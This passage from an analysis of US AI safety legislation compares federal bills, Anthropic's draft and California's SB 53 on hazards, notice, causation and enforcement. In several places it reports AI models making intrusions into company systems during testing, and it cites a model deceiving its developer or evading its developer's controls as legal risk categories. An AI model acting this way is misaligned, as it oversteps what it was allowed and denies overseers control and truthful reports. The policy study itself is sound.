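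Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised bill with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would set up evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. They differ in what leads the government to act:

| Bill | Who evaluates the model | What the government could do |
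|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff working inside AI companies | Set safety standards and block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval because its model is advanced, whether or not anyone has identified a particular hazard. Reviewers could therefore consider dangers Congress had not thought of. They would still need criteria for refusing approval, and a developer could reasonably want to know those criteria before spending billions of dollars on training.

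The SAFE AI Act combines several approaches. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", a standard that defines the hazard almost entirely by its outcome. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues describe this liability as having no minimum number of deaths, so it might cover the intrusions that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models made during testing.

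Under another part of the SAFE AI Act, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. This requirement does not depend on identifying a hazard. The limits would give people more time to notice unexpected dangers, just as adding a chemical slowly gives operators more time to notice that a reaction is overheating. They could also delay useful models that turn out to be safe.

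Anthropic has circulated a much narrower proposal in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the confidential draft. The government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and would meet the same minimum levels of death, injury and damage as in California's law. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department.

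"Enumerated" accurately describes the draft's approach, because it combines a threshold for harm with a list. Unlike California's list, the draft's omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It may cover more cyberattacks, because Politico's summary does not mention California's requirement that the model act without human supervision.

### Consumer protection as a catch-all

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most industries under a general power that does not mention AI. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible violations, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The subpoenas do not mean that either company broke the law, but they show that the FTC could investigate without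 a new AI statute.

To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

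This test is almost the reverse of California's. It would fit a chatbot that slightly damaged the health of thousands of users, provided the FTC could show more than emotional distress. It fits a pathogen release much less well, because most victims would never have used the model and a court might not consider them injured as consumers.

Deception is often easier to prove, since the FTC can compare what a company promised with what it did. A developer that promises to test every model and then skips a test may have misled its customers. This kind of enforcement can reward companies for writing vague frameworks, which contain fewer specific promises they could break. SB 53 creates a similar incentive by penalising large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, although it also requires those frameworks to address certain subjects.

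The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of its broad ban on unfair practices. It usually obtains an order first and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Consumer protection law can fill some of the gaps between AI statutes, but it was not designed to prevent a catastrophe.

### Fair notice

People should have notice of what the law requires before they are punished for breaking it. OSHA's recognition test serves this purpose, because an employer is not liable for a hazard that neither it nor its industry knew about. The word "foreseeable" in California's law has a similar effect. Hochul's objection to the first version of the RAISE Act was also about notice.

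However, notice matters less when a law requires a company to plan than when it punishes the company for causing harm. SB 53 mostly requires planning. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency, and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. If California asked developers to assess any foreseeable way that a model could kill more than 50 people, they would have more to investigate, but they would not automatically owe money for missing something.

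Uncertainty about which companies are covered is also limited, because developers can estimate their training compute and know their revenue. AGORA's copy of the law shows that the legislature wanted to keep coverage predictable. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of covered models and developers, it must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply and whether outsiders could check this. California could therefore keep a clear test for who is covered while defining hazards more broadly.

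A general duty for AI modelled on OSHA's might also make developers less willing to publish what they know about hazards. Their frameworks would be good evidence of which hazards the industry recognised, so naming a new one could expose a company to more enforcement.

### Proof of cause

After a disaster, someone may have to decide whether a model "materially" contributed to it. Suppose a group has a 5 percent chance of making a biological weapon without a model and a 20 percent chance with the model's help. If the group uses the model and succeeds, the probability that it would have failed without the model is (20 − 5)/20, or 75 percent. A court could reasonably find that the model had contributed, although the probabilities in a real case would be much harder to estimate.

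Causation is harder to prove when harm is spread over many users. Suppose 100 people in a large group of vulnerable users would have died by suicide in a given year anyway, and a chatbot raises the number to 120. The chatbot caused 20 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 120 is only 20/120, or about 17 percent. Civil courts usually require proof that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death, so every family might lose even if nobody disputed the overall figures. Evidence such as a victim's conversations with the chatbot could raise the probability in an individual case.

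Lawmakers can reduce this problem by changing what victims have to prove. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Lawmakers can also let a regulator act on statistical evidence about a group of users, without having to identify which deaths a product caused.

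When a law concerns future risks, nobody has to prove what caused a particular death. Under SB 53, a developer instead has to forecast what its models might do. But it sets its own capability thresholds and makes the assessment itself, so it may judge a risk immaterial because it has not looked closely enough.

### Acting before the harm

SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks and assess risks before a disaster, but its rules on incidents mostly apply after harm has occurred. Of its four kinds of critical safety incident, three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

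The incidents in which Anthropic's models entered real companies' systems hurt nobody, and Anthropic did not report that the models had tried to deceive it, so the incidents do not appear to meet any part of California's definition. The definition in the Great American AI Act draft did not require actual harm and would have suited near misses like these better.

California also has limited means of making developers comply. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law classes as a large developer, and 0.1 percent of the property damage that the law treats as catastrophic. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's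 suspicions. The law does protect employees who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. But the companies produce these summaries themselves, as chemical plants do with their hazard analyses.

A power to block models would do more to prevent harm, but requiring the danger to be imminent or immediate could delay its use. Suppose a model creates a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year, even if nobody knows of an attacker or a planned date. A developer could plausibly argue that the danger is not "imminent", as Anthropic's draft would require, or "immediate", the word the SAFE AI Act's sponsors used. A court might accept that argument until evidence of a particular plot appeared, and by then it could be too late to prevent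 the attack by blocking the model.

EPA's experience weakly supports this concern. Its power to issue orders under its general duty clause also requires imminent danger, and it used that power for a reactive hazard only once in about 12 years. EPA may have used it so rarely because it lacked the staff or information to find dangerous plants, rather than because the legal test was too strict.

AI regulators would also have trouble getting information. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would receive the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. If government evaluation were among the delayed measures, the Secretary would have to rely largely on developers and outside researchers to learn that a model was dangerous enough to stop.
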